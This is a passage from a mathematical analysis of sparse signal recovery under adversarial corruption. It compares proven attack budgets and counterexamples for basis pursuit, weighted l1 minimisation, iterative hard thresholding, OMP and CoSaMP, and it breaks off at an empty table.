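Suppose the true coefficients are three of those sixteen ones, and the adversary subtracts q from the signal. Then k = 3, t = 8 and kt = 24, below the uniqueness limit of 32. The true pair has an l1 norm of 3 + 8√2, or 14.3. But the same data also equal a signal with the other thirteen coefficients set to −1 and no corruption, which has an l1 norm of 13. Basis pursuit therefore does not return the true pair, even though it has fewer non-zero entries (11 against 13). With only two true coefficients, the true pair would have the smaller norm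 of the two, 13.3 against 14. The classical condition guarantees recovery with two coefficients, where its left side is 0.96, but not with three, where its left side is 1.08.

These examples show that the limit on the total k + t cannot be raised, but they all lie near one split, with one number about 3.4 times the other. Tropp cites them as proof of a stronger claim, that the condition on k and t is the best possible.

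For an example of failure at the extremes, take a 28-by-28 image that is dark except for one row of 28 pixels with value 1. Its two-dimensional Fourier transform has 28 non-zero coefficients, each of size 1. If the adversary sets one pixel of the line to zero, the true coefficients and corruption have l1 norms of 28 and 1, for a total of 29. Treating the remaining 27 bright pixels as corruption of a blank image gives a total of 27. Basis pursuit with η = 0 therefore does not return the line, even though the adversary changed only one pixel and kt is 28, far below the limit of 196.

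### Giving corruption its own price

In both counterexamples the true pair loses because a unit of corruption costs exactly as much as a unit of signal. The remedy is to minimise

‖x′‖₁ + λ‖e′‖₁

over the same set of explanations, for some positive weight λ. In the example of the line, the true explanation now costs 28 + λ and the blank image costs 27λ, so the true one is cheaper whenever λ exceeds 1.08. In the Hadamard example with three coefficients, corruption is too expensive rather than too cheap, and the truth beats the rival explanation when λ is below 0.88.

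A large λ makes the method reluctant to blame corruption. It protects signals with many coefficients but can handle fewer corrupted entries. A small λ does the reverse. Tropp's calculation carries over with the weights included, and the condition becomes

2μ²kt + μ·max(λt, k/λ) < 1.

The two terms in the maximum are equal when λ = √(k/t). With z = μ√(kt), the condition then becomes 2z² + z < 1, so again z < ½, or equivalently kt < n/(4c). With this weight, l1 minimisation recovers every exactly sparse signal up to the uniqueness limit, for every split between k and t.

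A direct proof of this result also covers signals with a tail. Let p and q be the errors in the estimated coefficients and the estimated corruption, and let P and Q be their l1 norms.

1. The estimate costs no more than the true pair. By the accounting at the start, P + λQ is therefore at most twice the cost of the errors at the true positions, ‖p_K‖₁ + λ‖q_T‖₁.
2. As before, F p + q has length at most 2η. Apart from this remainder, each entry of p is at most μQ and each entry of q at most μP. Hence ‖p_K‖₁ ≤ μkQ + 2η√k and ‖q_T‖₁ ≤ μtP + 2η√t.
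3. Combining these with λ = √(k/t) gives (P + λQ)(1 − 2μ√(kt)) ≤ 8η√k.

If the tail is zero, the right-hand side is zero and recovery is exact. Otherwise the error in the coefficients is at most 8√k/(1 − 2√(ckt/n)) times the tail. This factor is finite everywhere below the uniqueness limit.

The next table gives the largest budget t that each condition covers for the Fourier transform with n = 784.

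| Sparsity level k | 2019 theorem (λ = 1) | Classical condition (λ = 1) | Weighted, λ = √(k/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 | 195 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 39 |
| 10 | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 40 | none | none | 4 |

Without a weight, k and t must each be below 1/μ, which is 28 here. Su (2015), surveying earlier results in *Compressed sensing with corrupted observations*, describes the same restriction for λ = 1 and the full Fourier basis, where guarantees without random assumptions require k and t each to be at most of order √n. The weight removes these separate limits and leaves only the limit on the product of k and t.

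*Compressed Sensing and Matrix Completion with Constant Proportion of Corruptions* (Li, 2011) uses the same weight for general measurement matrices. It proves stable recovery for any λ within a factor of two of √(k/t), provided the restricted isometry constant for 2k coefficients and 2t corrupted entries is below 1/18. For [F I] that constant is 2√(ckt/n), so the requirement is kt < n/(1296c). An image of 784 pixels does not meet this requirement even with k = t = 1.

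Adcock, Bao and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed sensing with sparse corruptions*, relax the threshold from 1/18 to √(8/33), about 0.49. They obtain √(k/t) by minimising the λ-dependent quantity in their theorem. For [F I] their condition is kt < 2n/(33c), about a quarter of the uniqueness limit, which allows k = t = 6 in the 784-pixel case. In return, their error bound is a fixed multiple of the tail, without a factor that grows like √k. The √(k + t) in the 2019 bound therefore comes from the proof technique, at least when kt is this small.

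Choosing λ requires an estimate of the ratio k/t, and so some knowledge of the attack, but the estimate can be rough. If λ is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the weighted condition still guarantees recovery for kt up to 54% of the uniqueness limit, or 105 instead of 195 in the 784-pixel case. Li notes that practitioners usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data.

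The weight with the best worst-case guarantee need not be the best for ordinary data. Adcock and colleagues tested several fixed weights on random sparse signals with random corruption, using Gaussian matrices and randomly chosen rows of a 256-point Fourier transform. The theoretical value √(k/t) was not the best choice, but the general trend matched the theory, with larger weights doing better when corrupted entries were few compared with large coefficients and smaller weights doing better when they were many. A procedure that learns the weights worked better than any fixed λ. It solves the l1 problem, resets each entry's weight to roughly the inverse of its estimated size, and repeats this for ten rounds. This penalises entries that look like zeros more heavily and large entries less, and the defender does not have to supply k/t. Adcock and colleagues have no recovery theorem for this version.

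## When do iterative hard thresholding and greedy pursuit recover the signal?

In each round of IHT, an error in the estimated corruption causes an error in the estimated coefficients, and vice versa. The rounds converge if the resulting error is always smaller than the one that caused it. Whether this happens depends on how strongly a few wave patterns can overlap with a few spikes, which the restricted isometry constant of [F I] measures.

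### The isometry constant of [F I]

Let p have at most k non-zero entries and q at most t. F preserves lengths, so

‖F p + q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² + 2⟨F p, q⟩,

with the real part of the last term if F is complex. Three steps bound that term.

1. The inner product is a sum of products of an entry of p, an entry of q and an entry of F. No entry of F exceeds √(c/n), so the sum is at most √(c/n)·‖p‖₁‖q‖₁.
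2. The l1 norm of a vector with k non-zero entries is at most √k times its length. The inner product is therefore at most √(ckt/n)·‖p‖‖q‖.
3. Since 2‖p‖‖q‖ is at most ‖p‖² + ‖q‖², the squared length of F p + q lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times ‖p‖² + ‖q‖², where δ = √(ckt/n).

Bafna and colleagues use this route for the lower bound. For the upper bound, they mistakenly equate ‖p‖ + ‖q‖ with the length of the stacked vector, but step 3 corrects this. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* reaches the same constant by bounding the eigenvalues of the matrix of overlaps.

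For the Fourier transform, the constant cannot be lowered when √n is a whole number and k and t are at most √n. If the k frequencies and t positions are all multiples of √n, every overlap between them is exactly 1/√n, and vectors p and q of equal length, each with equal entries, attain the bound.

### Why the rounds converge

The 2019 paper omits its convergence proof because the proof closely follows a textbook argument. *The benefits of acting locally* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and King-Roskamp, 2020) writes the argument out for vectors divided into any number of blocks, each with its own sparsity limit, which includes sparse corruption as the two-block case.

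Let M = [F I], let v be the true pair with x cut to its k largest coefficients, and let r be the image of the tail, so that y = M v + r. Let v′ be the current estimate and u = v′ + Mᵀ(y − M v′) the vector that IHT is about to threshold. Substituting for y gives

u − v = (I − MᵀM)(v′ − v) + Mᵀr.

Three sets of positions matter here: the true support, the old support of v′ and the new support that thresholding selects from u. Each contains at most k coefficients and at most t corrupted entries.

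1. On the new support, the next estimate equals u, so its error there is u − v.
2. If thresholding drops a true position, it keeps a false one in the same half whose entry in u is at least as large. At the false position v is zero, so that entry is pure error. The entries of v that thresholding drops therefore have a combined length of at most √2 times the length of u − v on the positions where the true and new supports differ.
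3. Adding the squares from steps 1 and 2 shows that the next error is at most √3 times the length of u − v on the true and new supports together.
4. The old error v′ − v sits on the true and old supports. Step 3 looks at its effect on the true and new supports, so all three sets enter, with up to 3k coefficients and 3t corrupted entries. By restricted isometry at that size, I − MᵀM passes on at most a fraction δ₃ of the old error.

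Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most ρ = √3·δ₃ and adds at most √3·√(1 + δ₂)·η, where η is the length of the tail and δ₂ is the constant for 2k and 2t entries. The multiplier is below 1 when δ₃ < 1/√3, or about 0.577. For [F I], δ₃ is √(c·3k·3t/n), or 3√(ckt/n), so the requirement becomes

kt < n/(27c).

The factor 27 is a product of three threes. One comes from the thresholding step, one from tripling k and one from tripling t.

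After j rounds from a zero start, the error in the coefficients is at most

ρʲ·√(‖x_k‖² + ‖e‖²) + τη, with ρ = √(27ckt/n) and τ = √3·√(1 + 2√(ckt/n))/(1 − ρ),

where x_k is the vector of the k largest coefficients. The first term falls below a chosen ε after ln(√(‖x_k‖² + ‖e‖²)/ε)/ln(1/ρ) rounds. A larger corruption delays the answer but does not spoil it. In a 28-by-28 image with the Fourier transform and k = t = 2, ρ is 0.37, so an adversary who makes every corrupted entry a thousand times larger costs the defender seven more rounds. The final error is at most 2.9 times the tail. For k = t = 5, close to the limit, ρ is 0.93 and the final error bound is 28 times the tail. Shrinking the initial error by a factor of a million then takes up to 185 rounds instead of 14.

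The condition depends only on the product kt, so IHT does not need a weight like the one basis pursuit requires for uneven splits. Adcock and colleagues find the same contrast for general matrices. Their isometry condition for unweighted l1 minimisation tightens as the blocks' sparsity limits become more unequal, while their condition for IHT does not change. They cite earlier work showing that this tightening is unavoidable for l1, up to constants.

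### A larger range that leaves the corruption in the error

The 2019 theorem also contains a guarantee for kt < n/(8c), more than three times the range above. Its error bound is

ρʲ‖x_k‖ + 2(η + ‖e‖)/(1 − ρ), with ρ = √(8ckt/n).

The proof follows only the coefficients. It charges every corrupted entry that IHT fails to select at its full size, and this puts ‖e‖, the length of the corruption, into the bound. (The proof links rounds that are two apart, so it yields one factor of ρ for every two rounds, and the number of rounds in the theorem should be about twice as large.)

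The extra term removes most of the guarantee's value against this adversary, who may choose any magnitude. Returning a blank image gives an error of ‖x_k‖, so the bound is larger than a blank image's error once ‖e‖ exceeds half of ‖x_k‖. Plain compression without any correction also does at least as well as the bound, since its error is at most 2(η + ‖e‖) for any k and t. The bound therefore cannot show that IHT removes any corruption. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, changing 30 of them gives ‖e‖ of at most 5.5. The extra term, which is at least 2‖e‖, is then finite but large for an image whose length cannot exceed 28.

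### The 2018 theorem

Bafna and colleagues take their convergence result from the work on model-based compressive sensing. If the isometry constant for 3k and 3t entries is at most 0.1, the error halves in every round and ends at no more than four times the tail. They define the constant with lengths rather than squared lengths. In squared lengths the requirement is δ₃ ≤ 0.19, which for [F I] means kt of at most about n/(250c). For a 28-by-28 image, the result covers kt up to 3 with the Fourier transform, but it does not cover even k = t = 1 with the cosine transform, which they used in their experiments.

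Their isometry lemma assumes that t is at most a small constant times n/k, but the main theorem omits this assumption, as the 2019 paper points out. Without the assumption, the theorem is false, because it would imply exact recovery even for the split combs, which have no tail.

The main theorem also states a sharper bound than the convergence result, namely that the error in the k largest coefficients is of order √(kt/n) times the tail, which can be much smaller than the tail. The proof correctly shows that each entry of Fᵀ(y − e′), where e′ is the final estimate of the corruption, is close to the true coefficient. The next step, that the k largest entries of the two vectors are also close, fails when coefficients nearly tie. If the kth and (k+1)th largest coefficients are 1.00 and 0.99, a disturbance of just over 0.01 can swap them, and the error is then about 1. The 2019 paper repeats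 this step when it rederives the sharper bound, but its bound with kt < n/(27c) does not depend on that step.

### Better constants

In *Improved RIP-Based Bounds for Guaranteed Performance of two Compressed Sensing Algorithms*, Zhao and Luo (2020) report that the threshold for δ₃ rose from 1/√32 to 1/√8 and then to 1/√3, and they raise it to (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. For [F I], these four thresholds correspond to kt below n/(288c), n/(72c), n/(27c) and n/(23.6c).

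Zhao and Luo improve the guarantee by lowering the bound on how much thresholding can increase the error, from a factor of √3 to the golden ratio, 1.618. No smaller factor works in general. For example, if k = 1, the true vector is (0, 1.618) and IHT thresholds (1, 1), it may break the tie by keeping the first entry. The error then rises from 1.18 to 1.90, a factor of 1.618. Zhao and Luo conjecture that 0.618 is the best possible threshold for IHT with a general matrix. *Scaled-Gradient Hard Thresholding Algorithms for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2026) studies a wider family of gradient steps and obtains the same threshold for plain IHT.

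The improvement carries over to sparse corruption because the thresholding proof uses only the fact that the output is the closest sparse vector to the input. This holds separately in each half, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors of the two halves.

A larger gain is available from the structure of [F I], which the general theorems ignore. If the estimates are wrong by p in the coefficients and q in the corruption, then

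(I − MᵀM)(p, q) = −(Fᵀq, F p).

Each iteration moves all of the error between the coefficients and the corruption, as in the four-entry example. The error in the corruption lies on the true and old corrupted positions, at most 2t in total, and only its effect on the true and new coefficients, at most 2k in total, matters. The bound never combines the old and new supports of the same half, so the relevant constant is 2√(ckt/n) instead of 3√(ckt/n). IHT converges when the golden ratio times this constant is below 1, which holds whenever kt < n/(10.5c).

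*Towards optimal algorithms for the recovery of low-dimensional models with linear rates* (2024) also replaces 3k by 2k, for general matrices. Its result does not obviously apply here, because I − MᵀM preserves the length of every vector when M = [F I]. The error shrinks only because it spreads over many positions and thresholding ignores most of them.

Measuring errors in the l1 norm gives a slightly better condition and a shorter proof. Suppose first that there is no tail, and let B be the l1 norm of the error in the corruption estimate.

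1. That error changes each coefficient by at most ω = μB.
2. IHT keeps k coefficients, and each is wrong by at most ω.
3. If IHT drops a true coefficient, it keeps a false one in its place. The false one has size at most ω, so the dropped one appeared to be no larger than ω, and its true size is at most 2ω. At most k true coefficients can be missing.
4. The new error in the coefficients therefore has an l1 norm of at most kω + 2kω = 3μkB.

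The same count in the other direction gives a factor of 3μt. Two rounds together multiply the error by at most 9μ²kt, which is 9ckt/n, so IHT recovers every exactly sparse signal when

kt < n/(9c).

If there is a tail, the same argument shows that the error in the coefficients settles at no more than 4.3√k/(1 − 9ckt/n) times the tail's length. For k = t = 5 in the 28-by-28 Fourier case, this is 13 times the tail's length instead of 28. The new bound covers almost the same range as the 2019 bound for kt < n/(8c), but it no longer depends on the length of the corruption.

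The table gives the largest budget t that each condition covers for the Fourier transform with n = 784.

| Sparsity level k | 2018: kt ≤ n/(250c) | 2019: kt < n/(27c) | Golden ratio: kt < n/(23.6c) | l1 count: kt < n/(9c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 29 | 33 | 87 |
| 5 | none | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| 10 | none | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | none | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | none | none | none | 2 |

The algorithm is the same in every column, so the values differ only because the proof techniques differ. The value in the last column is still a factor of 2.25 below the uniqueness limit n/(4c), and these proofs leave open whether IHT can fail between the two.

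### Orthogonal matching pursuit

OMP never discards a column it has chosen, so one wrong early choice can ruin the result, and the proof has to show that every choice is right. When there is no tail, this follows in one line from Tropp's exact recovery condition.

Let S be the set of true columns, and suppose OMP has so far chosen only from S. The residual is then a linear combination of columns in S, so its inner product with any column a outside S equals its inner product with the least-squares approximation of a by columns in S. If the absolute values of the weights in that approximation sum to less than 1 for every such a, the residual's largest inner product in absolute value is with a column in S, so OMP chooses from S again. The least-squares refit makes the residual perpendicular to the columns already chosen, so OMP never picks a column twice and finishes after at most k + t steps.

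OMP therefore recovers every exactly sparse signal when 2μ²kt + μ·max(k, t) < 1, which is the classical condition for unweighted basis pursuit. For the Fourier transform with n = 784, this condition holds up to k = t = 13, while the conditions for IHT hold up to k = t = 9 at most.

The weight that lets basis pursuit handle uneven splits also works for a greedy method. The method divides each spike's inner product with the remainder by λ = √(k/t) before comparing it with those of the wave patterns. The one-line proof still holds with weighted sums, and the condition becomes kt < n/(4c). With the right weight, a greedy method therefore recovers every exactly sparse signal up to the uniqueness limit, as weighted l1 minimisation does.

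Both results assume that the tail is zero. A nonzero tail adds a part to the remainder that no combination of true columns can produce. OMP can mistake this part for a coefficient or a corrupted entry, particularly when the true ones it has yet to find are small. Adcock and colleagues propose a variant that stops choosing columns from a half once that half reaches its limit of k or t. They test it numerically but do not prove a guarantee. In the exactly sparse case, the proof above also covers their variant, because a half that has reached its limit has only wrong columns left to choose.

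### CoSaMP

Compressive sampling matching pursuit (CoSaMP) combines greedy pursuit with hard thresholding. In each round, it selects the 2k wave patterns and 2t spikes that correlate best with the remainder and adds them to the current support. It then refits the whole support by least squares and keeps only the k largest coefficients and t largest corrupted entries. This last step lets it drop a wrongly chosen column, which OMP cannot do.

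The candidate set now holds up to 3k and 3t entries, and adding the true support brings the total to 4k and 4t. Adcock and colleagues prove that the block version converges when the isometry constant at that size is below 0.478, which for [F I] means kt < n/(70c). Zhao and Luo's threshold of 0.5102 improves this bound to about n/(61.5c), which allows kt up to 12 in the 784-pixel Fourier case. CoSaMP has a smaller proven range than IHT, although each round takes more computation, because the general proof requires isometry on larger sets. This smaller range need not reflect how the algorithm performs.

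### What happens if k or t is wrong

Suppose IHT keeps k′ coefficients and t′ corrupted entries, at least as many as the true numbers k and t. In the l1 count, the entries it keeps contribute k′ω and the dropped ones at most 2kω. IHT therefore still recovers an exactly sparse signal when

(k′ + 2k)(t′ + 2t) < n/c.

When the signal is very sparse, the condition still holds for fairly large overestimates of the number of corrupted pixels. With the Fourier transform, n = 784, k = k′ = 5 and eight corrupted pixels, any t′ from 8 to 36 satisfies it. The margin is much smaller for less sparse signals. At k = k′ = 40, the condition allows t′ up to 4 with one corrupted pixel, and allows no overestimate with two.

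Setting k too low moves some large coefficients into the tail. This can cause serious damage, but the amount depends on the clean image and the adversary cannot increase it. Setting t too low lets the adversary control the damage. If t′ + 1 pixels each carry an error of size E, even an estimate with perfect coefficients leaves one of those errors in the data, and in the next round it spreads to every Fourier coefficient. A defender who is unsure should err towards a larger t′, as far as the condition allows. Bafna and colleagues avoided the problem in one set of tests, where the attack determined its own budget for each image, by giving IHT that exact number.

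A 2014 theorem by Jain and colleagues, restated in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025), shows that IHT converges under a far weaker condition than a small isometry constant if it keeps more than 32 times as many entries as the true solution has. The matrix only has to avoid mapping any sparse vector to zero, where "sparse" allows more than 65 times as many nonzero entries as the true solution has. [F I] with the Fourier transform never meets this condition for a 28-by-28 image, because 28 sinusoids and 28 spikes cancel exactly, so the matrix maps a vector with only 56 nonzero entries to zero.

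*Robust Sparse Signal Recovery with Outliers* (Xu, Li and Zheng, 2026) notes that earlier thresholding methods for data with gross errors require the true sparsity k. To remove this requirement, it proposes a method that enlarges the support by one entry per round and measures the misfit by its l1 norm instead of estimating the corruption. The user still needs a rough idea of t, because the step size ignores the largest residuals and the cut-off depends on the fraction of outliers. Exact recovery holds with high probability for signals whose non-zero entries are all within a fixed factor of each other, so it is not a worst-case guarantee.

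## Does l1 minimisation really tolerate a larger attack budget?

*Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* says that in some cases basis pursuit has a recovery guarantee against a larger corruption budget than IHT. But it also says that the guarantee for basis pursuit can be expected to be weaker, because basis pursuit does not use the structure of [F I]. Each remark is right for some values of k and t, depending on the product kt and the imbalance between k and t.

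### One scale for all the conditions

Let u = ckt/n, and let r be the larger of k and t divided by the smaller, so r = 3 when k = 4 and t = 12. The sparse explanation is unique whenever u < 1/4.

The 2019 theorem for IHT requires u < 1/27, and r plays no part in it. The 2019 theorem for basis pursuit requires

(k + t)·max(k, t)·c/n < (1 − √u)².

If m is the smaller of k and t, the larger is rm and kt is rm². The product (k + t)·max(k, t) is then (1 + r)kt, so the left side is (1 + r)u. Taking square roots and solving for u gives

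u < 1/(1 + √(1 + r))².

The classical condition, which covers both unweighted l1 minimisation and OMP when there is no tail, becomes 2u + √(ur) < 1 in the same way. The table gives the largest u that each condition allows.

| r | IHT, 2019 | Basis pursuit, 2019 | Classical l1 and OMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/27 | 1/5.8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/27 | 1/10.5 | 1/7.5 |
| 16 | 1/27 | 1/26 | 1/20 |
| 25 | 1/27 | 1/37 | 1/29 |
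| 100 | 1/27 | 1/122 | 1/104 |

When k and t are equal, the 2019 theorem for basis pursuit allows a product kt 4.6 times as large as the IHT theorem does. This advantage shrinks as k and t become more unequal and vanishes at r = 16.6, where 1 + √(1 + r) = √27. Beyond that, the IHT theorem allows more corruption than the 2019 theorem. The classical condition allows more than the IHT theorem up to r = 23.1.

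These crossovers change whenever someone improves a proof. Zhao and Luo's better constant for IHT lowers them to 13.9 and 19.7. The 2019 paper's other range for IHT, u < 1/8, would put the crossover with that paper's basis pursuit theorem at 2.3, but the error bound for this range grows with the corruption.

### Budgets for a small image

The table below gives attack budgets calculated from the theorems for n = 784 and c = 2. The third column uses the condition kt < n/(9c), which comes from the count of l1 errors in the previous section. The last column gives the uniqueness limit, which l1 minimisation also reaches if it weights the corruption by λ = √(k/t).

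| Sparsity level k | IHT, 2019 | IHT, l1 count | Basis pursuit, 2019 | Classical l1 and OMP | Uniqueness and weighted l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 43 | 15 | 17 | 97 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 13 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 16 | none | 2 | none | 2 | 6 |

If we compare only the two 2019 theorems, basis pursuit has a clearly larger attack budget than IHT, with 11 against 3 at k = 4 and 8 against 1 at k = 8. The paper tested recovery from random corruption with k = 4 and t = 3 for IHT and with k = t = 8 for basis pursuit, so its tests don't compare the two budgets at the same k.

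The budgets also depend on c. Each of those tests uses the largest t that its theorem allows at c = 2, the value for a one-dimensional cosine transform. For a two-dimensional cosine transform, c is close to 4, which roughly halves every limit on kt. At k = 4, the budget is then 1 for IHT, 6 for basis pursuit, 8 under the classical condition and 12 for uniqueness. At k = 8, the budgets are 0, 2, 5 and 6, in the same order. With c = 4, neither test falls within its theorem, and k = t = 8 exceeds even the uniqueness limit, since kt is 64 and the limit is 49.

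All these signals are much sparser than real images. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients for handwritten digits. At k = 40, neither 2019 theorem covers even one corrupted pixel at c = 2, although the uniqueness limit allows two.

### Larger images reverse the order

If k stays fixed while the image grows, the IHT budget grows in proportion to n, because the theorem limits only the product kt. The basis pursuit theorem also requires both k and t to be below √(n/c), so its budget grows only in proportion to √n. The two budgets are equal when n/c is about 448k². For k = 4, that corresponds to an image of about 120 by 120 pixels at c = 2, or about 170 by 170 at c = 4.

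A 224-by-224 image has n = 50,176. With k = 4 and c = 2, the IHT theorem covers 232 corrupted pixels, the classical condition covers 150, and the basis pursuit theorem covers 133. With c = 4, the budgets are 116, 104 and 90, so the ranking is the same.

The reversal also occurs when the signal has many coefficients and the adversary changes very few entries. For n = 15,625, c = 2 and a single corrupted entry, the IHT theorem allows k up to 289, while the basis pursuit theorem allows 79 and the classical condition 86. With c = 4, the limits are 144, 54 and 60, respectively.

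This second case is close to an experiment in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*. To defend against a one-pixel attack, the experiment enlarged small colour photographs to 125 by 125 pixels (n = 15,625) and kept 275 coefficients in each colour channel. The enlargement was meant to let the IHT theorem cover a large k. The theorem does cover the experiment at c = 2 and t = 1 per channel, but not at c = 4. The basis pursuit theorem covers it at neither value of c, so the paper's own setting favours the IHT guarantee.

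If k grows in proportion to the image size, neither theorem covers large images. With 5% of the coefficients large, k is n/20, and the IHT theorem requires t < 0.74/c, which rules out even one corrupted entry. The basis pursuit theorem requires n/20 < √(n/c), which fails for every n above 400/c.

### Error bounds near the edge of the range

When the signal has a tail, an attack budget is of little use if its error bound is very large. The next table compares the error bounds from the two 2019 theorems, as multiples of the tail's length, for n = 784, c = 2 and k = 4. For IHT, it gives the limit of the bound after many rounds.

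| Corruption budget t | IHT | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | no guarantee | 16 |
| 8 | no guarantee | 46 |
| 11 | no guarantee | about 700 |

IHT has the better bound for one or two corrupted entries. At t = 3, IHT is close to the limit of the range its bound covers, and basis pursuit has the better bound. The IHT multiplier approaches √3 as u goes to zero, but the basis pursuit multiplier is at least 2 + 2√(k + t) for any image size.

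At t = 3, the paper's refined IHT bound is 7.8 instead of 22, but its proof does not account for near-ties between coefficients. The l1 count avoids that problem and gives a bound of about 12. For basis pursuit at k = t = 8, the multiplier is about 480. A sharper certificate bound that follows from Tropp's calculation reduces it to 65, so most of the 480 also comes from looseness in the proof.

A useful baseline for these numbers is the error of returning a blank image, which is the length of the k largest coefficients. An error bound with a multiplier of 480 is below this baseline only if the tail has less than about 1/230,000 of the energy of the eight coefficients kept. For basis pursuit at k = 4 and t = 3, the tail may have up to 1/200 of the kept energy, and for IHT with its unrefined bound, up to 1/490. A photograph or a handwritten digit is unlikely to meet any of these requirements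 with four or eight coefficients, so the large budgets at the edge of each range matter mainly for signals that are almost exactly sparse.

### Why the proofs give different ranges

Much of the gap at equal k and t comes from how many supports each proof covers. The dual certificate for l1 requires isometry only on the true support, where the constant is √u. The textbook proof for IHT requires it on the true, old and new supports together, where the constant is 3√u. The factor of three makes the condition on u nine times stricter. If the IHT proof required isometry only on the true support, its condition would loosen from u < 1/27 to u < 1/3, which is even weaker than the uniqueness condition.

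The l1 count recovers much of this loss for [F I]. Its condition, u < 1/9, gives IHT a budget that the 2019 theorem for basis pursuit exceeds only when r is below 3, and the classical condition only when r is below 5.4. In the small image above, with k = 4, the IHT budget rises from 3 under the 2019 theorem to 10, while the basis pursuit budget stays at 11.

We can also compare the methods by using restricted isometry for both. Adcock and colleagues prove that l1 minimisation succeeds if the isometry constant for 2k coefficients and 2t corrupted entries is below

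1/√(1 + (1/(2√2) + √η)²).

Without a weight, η is 1 + r. For [F I] the isometry constant is 2√u, so at r = 1 the condition is u < 1/16.5. This gives l1 an advantage of 1.6 over the IHT theorem, or 1.4 over Zhao and Luo's version, instead of 4.6. The advantage over the IHT theorem disappears at r = 3.2, so the crossover at 16.6 depends on pairing a coherence argument for l1 with a general isometry argument for IHT.

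The decline with r instead occurs because unweighted l1 minimisation gives the same weight to coefficients and corrupted entries. The limit from Adcock and colleagues stays at 1/16.5 for every split when the weight is λ = √(k/t).

A proof that ignores the two halves can give an even weaker guarantee. The standard coherence condition limits only the total k + t. In the small image with c = 2, it allows ten non-zero entries, so t is at most 6 for k = 4 and at most 2 for k = 8. The classical condition raises these limits on t to 14 and 10 by using the fact that the columns within each half are perpendicular. Studer and colleagues make the same criticism of the standard condition, and obtain less restrictive thresholds by using separate dictionaries for the signal and the corruption.

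### The gap is not between convex and greedy methods

Whether a method is convex or greedy does not determine the size of its proven range. OMP is greedy but shares the classical condition with basis pursuit, so it has the same advantage over the IHT theorem at r = 1 and the same disadvantage at r = 100. Tropp calls it remarkable that one natural condition suffices for such different techniques. CoSaMP is also greedy, and its proven range, u below about 1/61.5, is smaller than that of IHT.

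Greedy algorithms and basis pursuit do differ on signals with a tail or noise. *RIP-Based Near-Oracle Performance Guarantees for Subspace-Pursuit, CoSaMP, and Iterative Hard-Thresholding* (2010) notes that the success of greedy algorithms depends on the size of the signal's entries and on the noise power, while that of basis pursuit does not. It then proves guarantees for IHT, CoSaMP and subspace pursuit (a close relative of CoSaMP) that are uniform in the same sense as those for convex methods. IHT is therefore like basis pursuit in this respect, although it is as simple to run as a greedy method.

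OMP also has an error guarantee when there is a tail, but over a smaller range. Tropp proves that if the overlaps of any column with m others always sum to at most 1/3, then OMP's error in fitting the data after m steps is at most √(1 + 6m) times the smallest error possible with m columns. For [F I] the overlaps sum to at most mμ. Let m = k + t. The true pair fits y to within the tail's length η, so the difference between OMP's pair and the true pair, multiplied by [F I], has length at most (1 + √(1 + 6m))η. That difference has at most 2m non-zero entries, so its isometry constant is at most mμ. The error in the estimates is therefore at most

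(1 + √(1 + 6m))/√(1 − mμ)

times the tail. In the small image with c = 2, this covers k + t up to 6. At k = 4 and t = 2, the multiplier is 8.5, compared with 7.6 for IHT and 12 for basis pursuit.

### A signal that IHT recovers and plain l1 does not

A method may still work outside the range where it is proven to work, so a larger proven range does not show that one method tolerates more corruption than the other. The proven range of IHT, for example, grew twelvefold while the algorithm stayed the same, and Zhao and Luo still describe the best possible isometry bound for IHT as an open question. To show that one method really tolerates more corruption, we need a signal on which the other fails.

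The bright line from the section on l1 minimisation is such a signal. It is a row of 28 pixels, and the adversary darkens one of them. In the two-dimensional Fourier transform, k is 28 and t is 1, so r is 28 and u is 1/28, which is just within the range the IHT theorem covers.

Unweighted basis pursuit with η = 0 returns a blank image and treats the 27 remaining bright pixels as corruption. The damaged image y is a dual certificate for this answer. It equals 1 at the 27 bright pixels and 0 elsewhere, and none of its Fourier coefficients exceeds 27/28 in size, so every other explanation of y has a larger l1 norm.

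OMP makes the same mistake. At the first step, each bright pixel has an inner product of 1 with the data, and the best wave pattern has 27/28, so OMP selects a bright pixel. This lowers the inner products of the wave patterns further, and OMP keeps selecting bright pixels until it has selected all 27.

IHT with k = 28 and t = 1 can label only one pixel as corrupted, so it cannot treat the whole line as corruption. In round 1 it finds the 28 correct coefficients, each with size 27/28, but labels one of the bright pixels as corrupted. In round 2 it subtracts its estimate of the line from the data. This leaves the darkened pixel at −27/28 and the other pixels of the row at 1/28, so IHT selects the darkened pixel. From round 3 onwards every coefficient is within 0.3% of its true value. Weighted l1 minimisation with λ = √28 also recovers the line.

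The failure occurs at u = 0.036, close to where the classical guarantee ends for r = 28 (u = 0.031). Feuer and Nemirovski's Hadamard example, with three coefficients and eight corrupted entries, has a more even split (r = 2.7). Basis pursuit also fails close to the end of the guarantee there, at u = 0.188 compared with 0.167. So plain l1 minimisation tolerates less corruption as the split becomes more uneven.

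### A signal that l1 recovers and IHT does not

A failure in the opposite direction can occur with only five entries. Take the discrete Fourier transform with n = 5 and a clean signal of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose only non-zero coefficient is √5, or about 2.24, at frequency 0. The adversary subtracts 1.9 from the first entry, so the defender receives y = (−0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1). With k = t = 1, u is 1/5 and r is 1. The left side of the classical condition is 0.85, so both basis pursuit and OMP recover the signal exactly.

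The table below shows how IHT behaves. Where several candidates tie, it shows one choice, and the others lead to the same outcome by symmetry. Sizes are absolute values because some estimates are complex.

| Round | Frequency kept | Size of coefficient | Entry labelled corrupted | Size of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
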